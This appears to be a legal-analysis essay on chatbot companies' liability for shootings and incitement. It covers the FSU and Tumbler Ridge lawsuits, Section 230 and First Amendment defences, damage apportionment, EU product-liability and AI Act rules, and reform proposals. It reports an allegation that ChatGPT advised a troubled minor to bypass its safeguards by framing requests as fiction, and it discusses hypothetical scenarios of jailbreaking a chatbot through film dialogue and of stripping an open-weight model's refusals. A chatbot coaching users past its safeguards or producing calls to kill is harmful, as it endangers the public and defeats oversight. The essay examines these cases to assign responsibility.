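Joshi argues that ChatGPT is a defective product, designed to keep users talking rather than to interrupt them, and that OpenAI failed to warn the public of its dangers. She points out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product on its website. Anticipating a Section 230 defence, she also argues that ChatGPT communicates directly with users and that OpenAI is responsible for developing the information used to train it.

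OpenAI replied in September that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By October it was asking the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it was not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). No decision on these motions was known by early December.

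The argument about knowledge has some force. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) observes that someone who is afraid of school shootings might well ask what would follow one. It also doubts that having to find the same facts elsewhere would have stopped Ikner's attack. Each question looks fairly innocent alone, since a student who wants a quiet lunch would also ask when the student union is busy. Joshi answers that the questions should be read together. Whether a careful company would have connected them depends on what its systems could detect in 2025 and how many harmless users the same test would have flagged, and neither side has yet had to prove either point.

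### Florida against OpenAI and Altman

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". That is doubtful, because a person who gave the same answers without knowing about the plan would lack the intent required for murder or complicity in it.

His civil suit, filed on 1 June, avoids this difficulty. In the complaint, Stan reports, Uthmeier calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings. He also wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, with possible penalties in the billions of dollars. The claims rest on consumer-protection law, and in September a federal judge sent them back to a state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman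 suit back to state court*. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

Consumer law is useful to governments because they can usually seek penalties for unfair or deceptive practices without proving that the practices caused a particular death. They may also be able to use it against the chief executive, since Florida courts have held individuals liable if they took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it. This is easier to prove than superior responsibility, which requires showing that a subordinate committed a crime. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's suit will probably serve as a model for other plaintiffs, whether or not the state wins.

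### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

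Survivors, families and witnesses are suing OpenAI and Altman for negligence in California. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37 in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said they sued because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued too.

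The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits mainly claim that OpenAI should have reported the shooter's conversations to the police. OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued the cases belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's policing, schools and gun laws.

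On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released five days later. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she withheld conversations about weapons and explosives. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a person who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The order is about whether the logs stay secret and does not rule on liability.

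Before the release, most accounts of what the chatbot had written came from the magazine *Mother Jones*, which relied partly on unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT had called a homemade ammunition device "super cute" and had told the shooter she could get past its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If the logs confirm the second claim, the chatbot itself suggested much the same trick the militia leader uses in scenario A.

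These plaintiffs have one clear advantage over Joshi. OpenAI had already judged this account alarming enough to ban, so it can hardly say it noticed nothing. But noticing a danger does not by itself create a duty to tell anyone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient to hold that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when officials released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that a chatbot company resembles the therapist, and that a threat to no particular person is enough to create a duty to warn. A Florida appeals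 court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, which helps OpenAI in the Florida State cases.

### How far these cases are from incitement

In each of these cases the chatbot was talking to one troubled person, who seems to have introduced the idea of violence. The victims were people who happened to be at a university or a school, not members of a group that the chatbot had told the user to attack. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent, sold a defective product or deceived its customers, and they do not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted people to die.

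In that respect the cases are easier to win than an incitement prosecution, but they are harder in another because the plaintiffs must prove causation. If OpenAI loses all of these suits, the judgments will establish that it failed to take reasonable care, not that it incited anyone.

Such cases are also still rare. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, cites a public database that linked 19 deaths to AI use between January 2025 and July 2026. A link means only that someone has cited a chatbot as a factor, not that the person would otherwise be alive.

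### Can a jury call words defective?

Companies and free-speech groups object that a negligence or product claim lets a jury punish lawful speech. The First Amendment limits civil damages as well as criminal penalties. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes Character Technologies' argument that courts have "consistently" dismissed such claims against media companies over harmful speech. In 1981, for example, a California court rejected a negligence claim against NBC over an assault that resembled a scene in a television film, because the film had not incited it.

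Courts have been just as reluctant to call information a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product. A chatbot could be treated either way, since it resembles the encyclopedia when it explains a war and the chart when it gives someone directions.

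FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, attacks the *Garcia* order in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It says that courts have always applied the First Amendment to new technologies as fully as to the printing press. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) makes the practical argument that if AI output is not speech, the government may decide which outputs are allowed. He thinks that is clearly worse than tolerating some infuriating ones. With that power, a government waging war against a minority could forbid chatbots to mention its massacres.

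In support of the suits, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that model output is not speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose. This explains why a model cannot be an inciter, but it is a less convincing reason to remove First Amendment protection from the output, because readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights when it struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the Rwandan genocide likewise has an interest in the answer, whether or not the model has any intent.

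A second reply is that some words help people commit crimes. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. McHugh reports that Perry followed at least 20 of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and Paladin later settled. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and a general chatbot has far more innocent uses than a murder manual.

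The most persuasive reply is to sue over what the company did rather than what the chatbot wrote. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A duty to keep a banned user from opening a new account would restrict very little speech. Forbidding every factual answer that a killer could use would restrict a great deal, and most of the people affected would be harmless. A ban on explicit calls to kill would fall somewhere between these, since such calls have little value outside fiction and history, but *Brandenburg* protects some of them in the United States.

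A duty to report users reduces their privacy, because it requires a company to watch their private conversations. It also depends on the police being willing to help. In Rwanda in April 1994, such a report would often have gone to officials who were organising the killing.

### From one conversation to thousands

The negligence theory in these cases was developed for a single user with a long history, and only part of it applies to a chatbot that urges thousands of people to attack a minority.

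The part about reasonable precautions carries over well. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For a chatbot, that condition is

*B* < *n* × *p* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *n* is the number of conversations, *p* is the chance that one conversation leads to a death that the precaution would have prevented, and *L* is the value placed on a life. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in ten million and *L* is $10 million. The expected harm from a single conversation is $1, so nobody would spend $20 million on retraining the model to prevent it. Over 100 million conversations, the expected harm is $100 million, and refusing to retrain the model looks negligent. A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that each conversation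 was very unlikely to end in violence.

Some precautions are not worth their cost even at scale. If human review costs $2 per conversation, reviewing 100 million conversations costs $200 million, twice the expected harm, and the ratio is the same for a single conversation. On these figures, a court should expect a company to fix its model or filters before expecting it to have someone read every conversation.

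The duty to warn fits scenario B poorly. OpenAI had months of conversations with the accused in Florida and had banned the shooter in Canada. A listener in scenario B may have used the chatbot once, to ask about prices, and nothing in his history would alarm anyone. The danger comes from the service rather than from him, so the company's failure is to keep running the service in that state. If managers had seen the answers, that failure would be easier to prove than a failure to warn, because nobody would have to work out one user's intentions.

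Causation also becomes harder to prove for each victim as the audience grows. Joshi has to connect one set of logs to one attack, but after a massacre, a family would first have to find out which of thousands of listeners killed their relative, and then show that the killer would not have done so without the chatbot. Most individual claims may therefore fail even when negligence on a large scale is clear.

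### Scenarios A and B

In scenario A, an American court would probably not let the chatbot company use Section 230 against relatives of the dead. The militia leader supplied the names and debts, but the model wrote the calls to kill, so the company helped create the part of each message that made it harmful. The relatives would have better evidence of dangerous output than Joshi, because the chatbot produced thousands of explicit calls to kill rather than factual answers. The company would reply that it knew nothing of the leader and that he had presented the messages as film dialogue. The relatives should therefore base their claim on the safeguards, and could argue that a reasonably designed system would have flagged as suspicious a film with several thousand characters who had real villages and debts. They would still have to show that the leader could not have managed without the chatbot.

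In scenario B, the station can hardly argue that the words are someone else's. Its technicians trained the model on its own programmes and it offered the service under its own name, so a court that followed the Munich ruling would treat the answers as the station's own. That would support a civil claim, but it would not prove the genocidal intent needed to convict a manager of incitement. The original developer is less connected to the output than Google was in *Garcia*. Google had allegedly helped build its models into the app, whereas this developer had no contact with the station, which altered the model before using it. Relatives could argue that the model was already defective when the developer published it, because its refusals were so easy to remove. The developer would answer that this is true of open-weight models in general, and that calling it a defect would in effect forbid publishing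 them.

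## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, platform and user

Civil courts can order several defendants to pay for the same death, even if none of them intended it. That matters after a massacre, because the people most at fault are often dead, in hiding or penniless, while an AI company may have plenty of money. How much the company owes depends on how local law divides damages among defendants.

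### Who pays for a bankrupt user?

A defendant is negligent if it owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, however carefully it designed and tested the product. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, while a victim cannot. Negligence and strict liability overlap in practice, because many American courts call a design defective only if the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

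If several defendants are at fault, the court also needs a rule for dividing the damages. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose a court awards families $100 million. It finds the user 60 per cent at fault, the deployer 30 per cent and the developer 10 per cent, but the user is insolvent.

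| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Families go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30m | $10m | $60m |
| Joint and several; families collect from the developer, which recovers the deployer's share | $30m | $70m | Nothing |
| Joint and several; court divides the user's share between the other two in proportion to their fault | $75m | $25m | Nothing |
| Joint and several only for a defendant more than half at fault | $30m | $10m | $60m |

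The developer's bill ranges from $10 million to $70 million depending on the rule, although the court's view of its fault never changes. The third rule divides the missing $60 million in the ratio 30 to 10, adding $45 million to the deployer's bill and $15 million to the developer's. In 1983, a California court similarly raised two solvent defendants' shares from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). The fourth rule, a compromise that some American states have adopted, does not help these families because the only defendant over the threshold has no money.

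The user in this example might be a murderer, and some courts treat deliberate crimes differently. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a Wal-Mart store and its landlord reduce their liability by blaming the gunman who had shot a man in the car park. The court reasoned that they should not benefit from a crime they had negligently failed to prevent. If a court applied that reasoning to a chatbot, the two companies would owe the whole $100 million between them. This could matter more to the families than any new AI statute, but only if the company had a duty to guard against the user's crime. OpenAI disputes that it had such a duty in the pending suits over shootings.

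### The new European product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, classifies software as a product. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, so a chatbot released in November 2026 could fall under different rules from one released in late December.

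The directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it and sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is therefore a manufacturer, and the model's developer can also be liable if the model is a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. Ordinary users are not liable under the directive. Platforms are mainly covered when they act as online marketplaces, although a platform could also be the manufacturer of its own app.

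Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. The broadcaster in scenario B removed the model's refusals, which clearly increases the danger. The broadcaster could argue that the developer had foreseen this change, but it would probably count as a manufacturer anyway because it put its own name on the service.

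The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The injured person does not have to be a customer, so a murder victim's family could bring a claim. Claimants must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the directive eases that burden. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

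If a family can show that the chatbot in scenario B gave out their address the day before the attack, but the station refuses to hand over its logs, the court would presume a defect. It could then presume that the defect caused the deaths, because murder at that address is the kind of harm one would expect from such an answer. The station could still win by proving that the killers never used the service or heard about the answer.

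Under the directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's act does not reduce what they owe. In the $100 million example, the families could collect the full sum from either company if both were liable for a defect, whatever the user had done.

Whether a call to kill is a defect at all is a harder question, and no court has decided it. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company would compare its chatbot's answers to that column. The families would reply that the defect is in the software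 that produced the answer, much as a navigation system is defective when it directs a driver off a pier. Their argument seems better, because the directive expressly covers software and its preamble mentions AI systems.

### Late laws and an abandoned one

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published about four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

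Delay in putting the directive into national law affects victims because a person cannot normally rely on EU directives directly against a private company. An Austrian family would have to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. According to a draft from the Council of the EU (2024), it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. In some cases, courts would have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and its AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims against platforms and other companies that are not manufacturers therefore still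 depend on each country's rules of proof.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs, and it uses two of the usual terms differently. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional work. The broadcaster in scenario B offers its chatbot to the public under the station's name, so the Act would treat it as a provider.

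In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed some of its most demanding rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the changes.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people they are talking to an AI system, mark AI-generated output and label deepfakes |
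| 2 December 2026 | Marking for systems that were on the market before August 2026; bans on AI-made sexual images of children and of people who have not consented |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

High-risk systems have the strictest rules. Providers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But a chatbot that answers questions about the news and the war is not on the high-risk list unless it is meant to influence votes, so the law would require more careful records from a company that sorts job applications with AI than from the station.

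The transparency duties apply to the station, which would have to tell listeners that they were talking to a machine, but this disclosure would not make a call to kill less dangerous. The ban on manipulation is more relevant, but a regulator would have to show that the system used manipulative or deceptive techniques that impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. A blunt instruction to attack the neighbours may not qualify.

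Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the model openly. A voluntary code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. The EU's AI Office can demand information, order a company to preserve its records and fine it. It can add penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. Fines and penalties go to the EU's budget, not to victims.

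Someone who alters an AI system can take on the original provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a company does so if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. For general-purpose models, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's rough test, which is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

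That test rarely applies to alterations like the one in scenario B. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals might take 10²⁰, about 1/33,000 of that. The broadcaster could therefore make the model far more dangerous without taking on any of the model developer's duties. The Product Liability Directive handles this better because its test is based on how the danger changed. Guidelines on substantial modification of high-risk systems were still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

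### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida Attorney General Uthmeier, who is suing OpenAI, called for criminal penalties against companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). It would let courts impose large fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor and suspend the company's activity in the state. The legislature would have to pass a bill before any of this took effect.

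"Practical control" resembles the effective control that international courts require of a superior, but it is control over a system instead of people. It avoids the problem of having no human subordinate, which the proposal to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" also tries to solve, and it does so without convicting anyone of genocide. The company in scenario A would easily meet the test. The original developer in scenario B designed and trained the model but had no control over how the station used it, so the result would depend on whether the test required all four kinds of control or only one.

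Much would also depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that the company knew about the crime. If they did not, a single answer that got past a good filter could make the company criminally liable. Requiring knowledge would bring the proposal close to ordinary complicity, although fines and a monitor suit a company better than prison does.

### Mock jurors and the machine's share

Under several liability, the percentages of fault a jury assigns determine how much victims can collect. Jurors may want to blame the AI system, but it cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested where jurors put that blame when they cannot assign it to the AI system.

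Researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four short cases. The cases were about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned a rule for turning fault into money and could change their answers while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

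About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their cases, accounting for 97 of the 389 usable answers. In 71 of those 97, at least some of the system's share later went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Three participants, for example, began with identical figures: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the system. One gave all of the system's 15 points to the company. Another divided them among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and cut the company's to 30.

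Much of this was proportional rescaling, like the second participant's, which is not obviously unfair. Only 26 of 95 answers shifted more blame to the victim or user than rescaling would. But even rescaling can reduce what victims collect. Suppose jurors assign 50 per cent to an insolvent user, 30 to the company and 20 to the AI system. If the company takes on the system's whole share, it owes half the damages. If the jurors instead rescale, the user's share rises to 62.5 per cent and the company's to 37.5 per cent, which is all the victims can collect under several liability.

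The rules about money had little effect. After learning a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payout, participants crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The researchers conclude that joint and several liability would probably not tempt jurors to invent fault for rich companies, and they propose it for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Their conclusion about jurors is somewhat stronger than the evidence, because the estimates for each rule were imprecise. For joint and several liability above a 51 per cent threshold, the estimates ranged from a slight shift against victims to a shift of 15 percentage points in their favour.

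All the participants had university degrees, and they decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury. The study also treated the developer and deployer as one company, so it cannot show how people would divide fault between them. All the harms were accidental, which is the study's biggest limit for cases of mass violence. A juror who sees photographs of a massacre may put nearly all the blame on the killers, or be so angry with the company that the killers' guilt does not reduce its share of the blame.

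### The scenarios against each test

The rows on EU law assume that the service is offered in the Union and that the victims live there.

| Test | A: militia leader and commercial chatbot | B: broadcaster and altered model | C: platform and supporters' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to genocide | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Public | Probably not | Probably, if such answers were regular | Yes |
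| Genocidal intent | Leader | Managers, only if they knew and wanted it | Supporters, probably |
| Causal link to a killing | Provable for some recipients | Strong where it located victims | Weak for the ranking system |
| Superior responsibility | Leader, for his own militia | Managers, only if a technician had the intent | Movement's leaders, perhaps |
| Aiding and abetting | Company: no | Managers, if they knew of the killings | Platform: doubtful |
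| Section 230 immunity | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely in most courts that have ruled |
| Negligence | Arguable against the company | Strong against the station | Arguable against the platform |
| EU product liability | Arguable against the company | Station, as manufacturer | Doubtful |
| EU regulatory duties | Model safety and transparency | Mainly transparency | Assessing the ranking system |

The obvious defendants in scenarios A and C are the militia leader, at least for instigation, and the supporters who posted the calls to kill. The AI system and the ranking system made these people's actions more effective without hiding them.

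In scenario B, there may be a period in which nobody commits an international crime. Suppose the chatbot starts calling for killings on Monday, the managers read the logs on Wednesday, and listeners plan to attack on Friday. Nobody at the station knows about the calls until Wednesday, and if the managers then care only about audience size, they lack the intent that incitement requires. They may have aided the attack if it goes ahead and they knew it was likely. But if the police stop the listeners on Thursday, there is no completed killing for the managers to have aided.

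This gap is serious because the crime of incitement is meant to let courts act before anyone dies. Anand's proposal would close it only by treating carelessness as a genocide crime, so a national offence for managers who know about the calls to violence and do nothing is still fairer.

The original developer in scenario B is unlikely to owe anything under any of the tests. That result is defensible if the developer took reasonable care before publishing the model, since the station chose the training texts and ran the service. It is harder to defend if the developer knew that anyone could remove the model's refusals in an afternoon and never considered the consequences.

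Civil law may also leave victims' families uncompensated because they cannot prove which attackers a platform influenced. If a ranking system raises participation in attacks by 60 per cent, the platform is responsible for three-eighths of the attackers, but no single family can show that its relative's killer was probably one of them. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The injured women could not tell which company had made the drug their mothers took, so the court made drug companies pay according to their market share. By analogy, the platform could pay each family 37.5 per cent of its loss. But in *Sindell* the drug had presumably caused the injuries and only the maker was unknown, whereas many of these families would be collecting from a platform that had nothing to do with their relative's death. A court would need excellent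 evidence of the 60 per cent increase before it ordered such payments.

### A duty to act after a warning

The most promising reform would require anyone running a chatbot or platform to act once they receive a specific warning. The Digital Services Act already puts similar pressure on European hosts to act on illegal posts. A law for chatbots could require operators to check reports that their service is producing calls for killings, stop those answers and record what they did. Managers who knew a report was true and still left the service unchanged could face a criminal penalty, even if nobody had died. In the example above, this duty would begin on Wednesday.

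The free speech objection is serious. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove certain hateful posts, because the heavy fines and short deadline would encourage them to remove lawful posts. A chatbot operator that received hundreds of complaints might similarly block every question about an ethnic conflict. The duty should therefore cover only explicit calls for violence, and the operator should not be punished for an honest mistake about a borderline answer. The operator could often comply by retraining the model or adding a filter, without removing other people's posts.

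Even this narrow duty might be partly unconstitutional in the United States, where *Brandenburg* protects some calls for violence. American legislators could base the duty on conduct instead, for example by requiring companies to close the accounts of users they know to be planning murders. That would help in scenario A but do little about scenario B.

A small company can reasonably ask for more time to investigate than Meta or OpenAI would need. It should still have to act on a clear warning, since switching off a small service usually takes a few minutes at most. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, the duty to act should fall on whoever runs each copy.

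### Records that could also endanger people

A duty to act is much harder to enforce if the operator can delete the evidence. Operators should keep the warnings they receive and each version of the model, its standing instructions and its filters, perhaps for ten years. A court could then see from these records who changed the system and when. The records contain little private information, and even a small company could store them fairly cheaply.

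Conversation logs are more sensitive. A log might show that a listener belongs to the targeted minority, opposes the government or is hiding someone. A government planning a massacre could use such logs to choose whom to kill, as the guards at Rwandan roadblocks used identity cards. It would be safer to delete most conversations after a short period than to keep them permanently, and to let an independent court order their preservation when violence begins. This would lose some evidence, especially about the months before an attack.

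Record-keeping also does not help with private copies of an open-weight model, because a militia running one on a laptop will not keep logs that a prosecutor could use.

### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability would compensate victims even if nobody at the company had received a warning. The EU already applies it to defective products. Some reformers would make AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, even without a defect. Swart's proposal goes further, applying strict liability under international criminal law, but legislators could create a civil version without calling anyone a criminal.

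The risk is that companies would avoid any subject on which a mistake could ruin them. The US Supreme Court recognised this problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Under such a law, a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. That was a criminal case, but a company facing a $100 million judgment has a similar incentive. Liability for a defect is less dangerous to speech, because a company can defend itself by showing that its product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

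Strict liability also helps victims only if the company can pay. Legislators could require insurance, as most countries do for cars. If a chatbot had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs. OpenAI could easily afford the premium, but it could bankrupt a company with five employees. Insurers would also struggle to estimate the risk, because massacres are rare and one fault could affect thousands of people at once. Commercial policies often exclude war, so they might not cover a massacre committed during one.

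A compensation fund would avoid some of these problems. The European Union lets countries use such funds when victims of defective products cannot recover from an insolvent company, and prefers that the funds not rely on public money. A fund financed by a levy on revenue would charge small developers little and could pay victims' families without a trial over which killer had used which chatbot. It would give each company less reason to be careful, unless companies with poor safety records paid more.

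None of these measures works well for open-weight models. A levy on revenue raises nothing from a developer who gives a model away, and requiring insurance would prevent most universities and volunteers from releasing models. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer in scenario B might lose that exemption by prohibiting calls to violence in its licence, because free and open-source licences normally allow any use.

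Making developers strictly liable for every altered copy would probably end the publication of powerful models. That would make scenario B harder to carry out, but it would not remove existing copies from circulation, and it would hurt people who use these models for good reasons, such as researchers who test their safety or groups that build tools in languages the big companies neglect. A more proportionate rule would require developers to test, before publishing a powerful model, how easily others can remove its refusals and how much more dangerous that makes it, and to withhold the model if the danger is extreme. The danger from calls to kill may seldom justify withholding a new model, because many published models can already write them.
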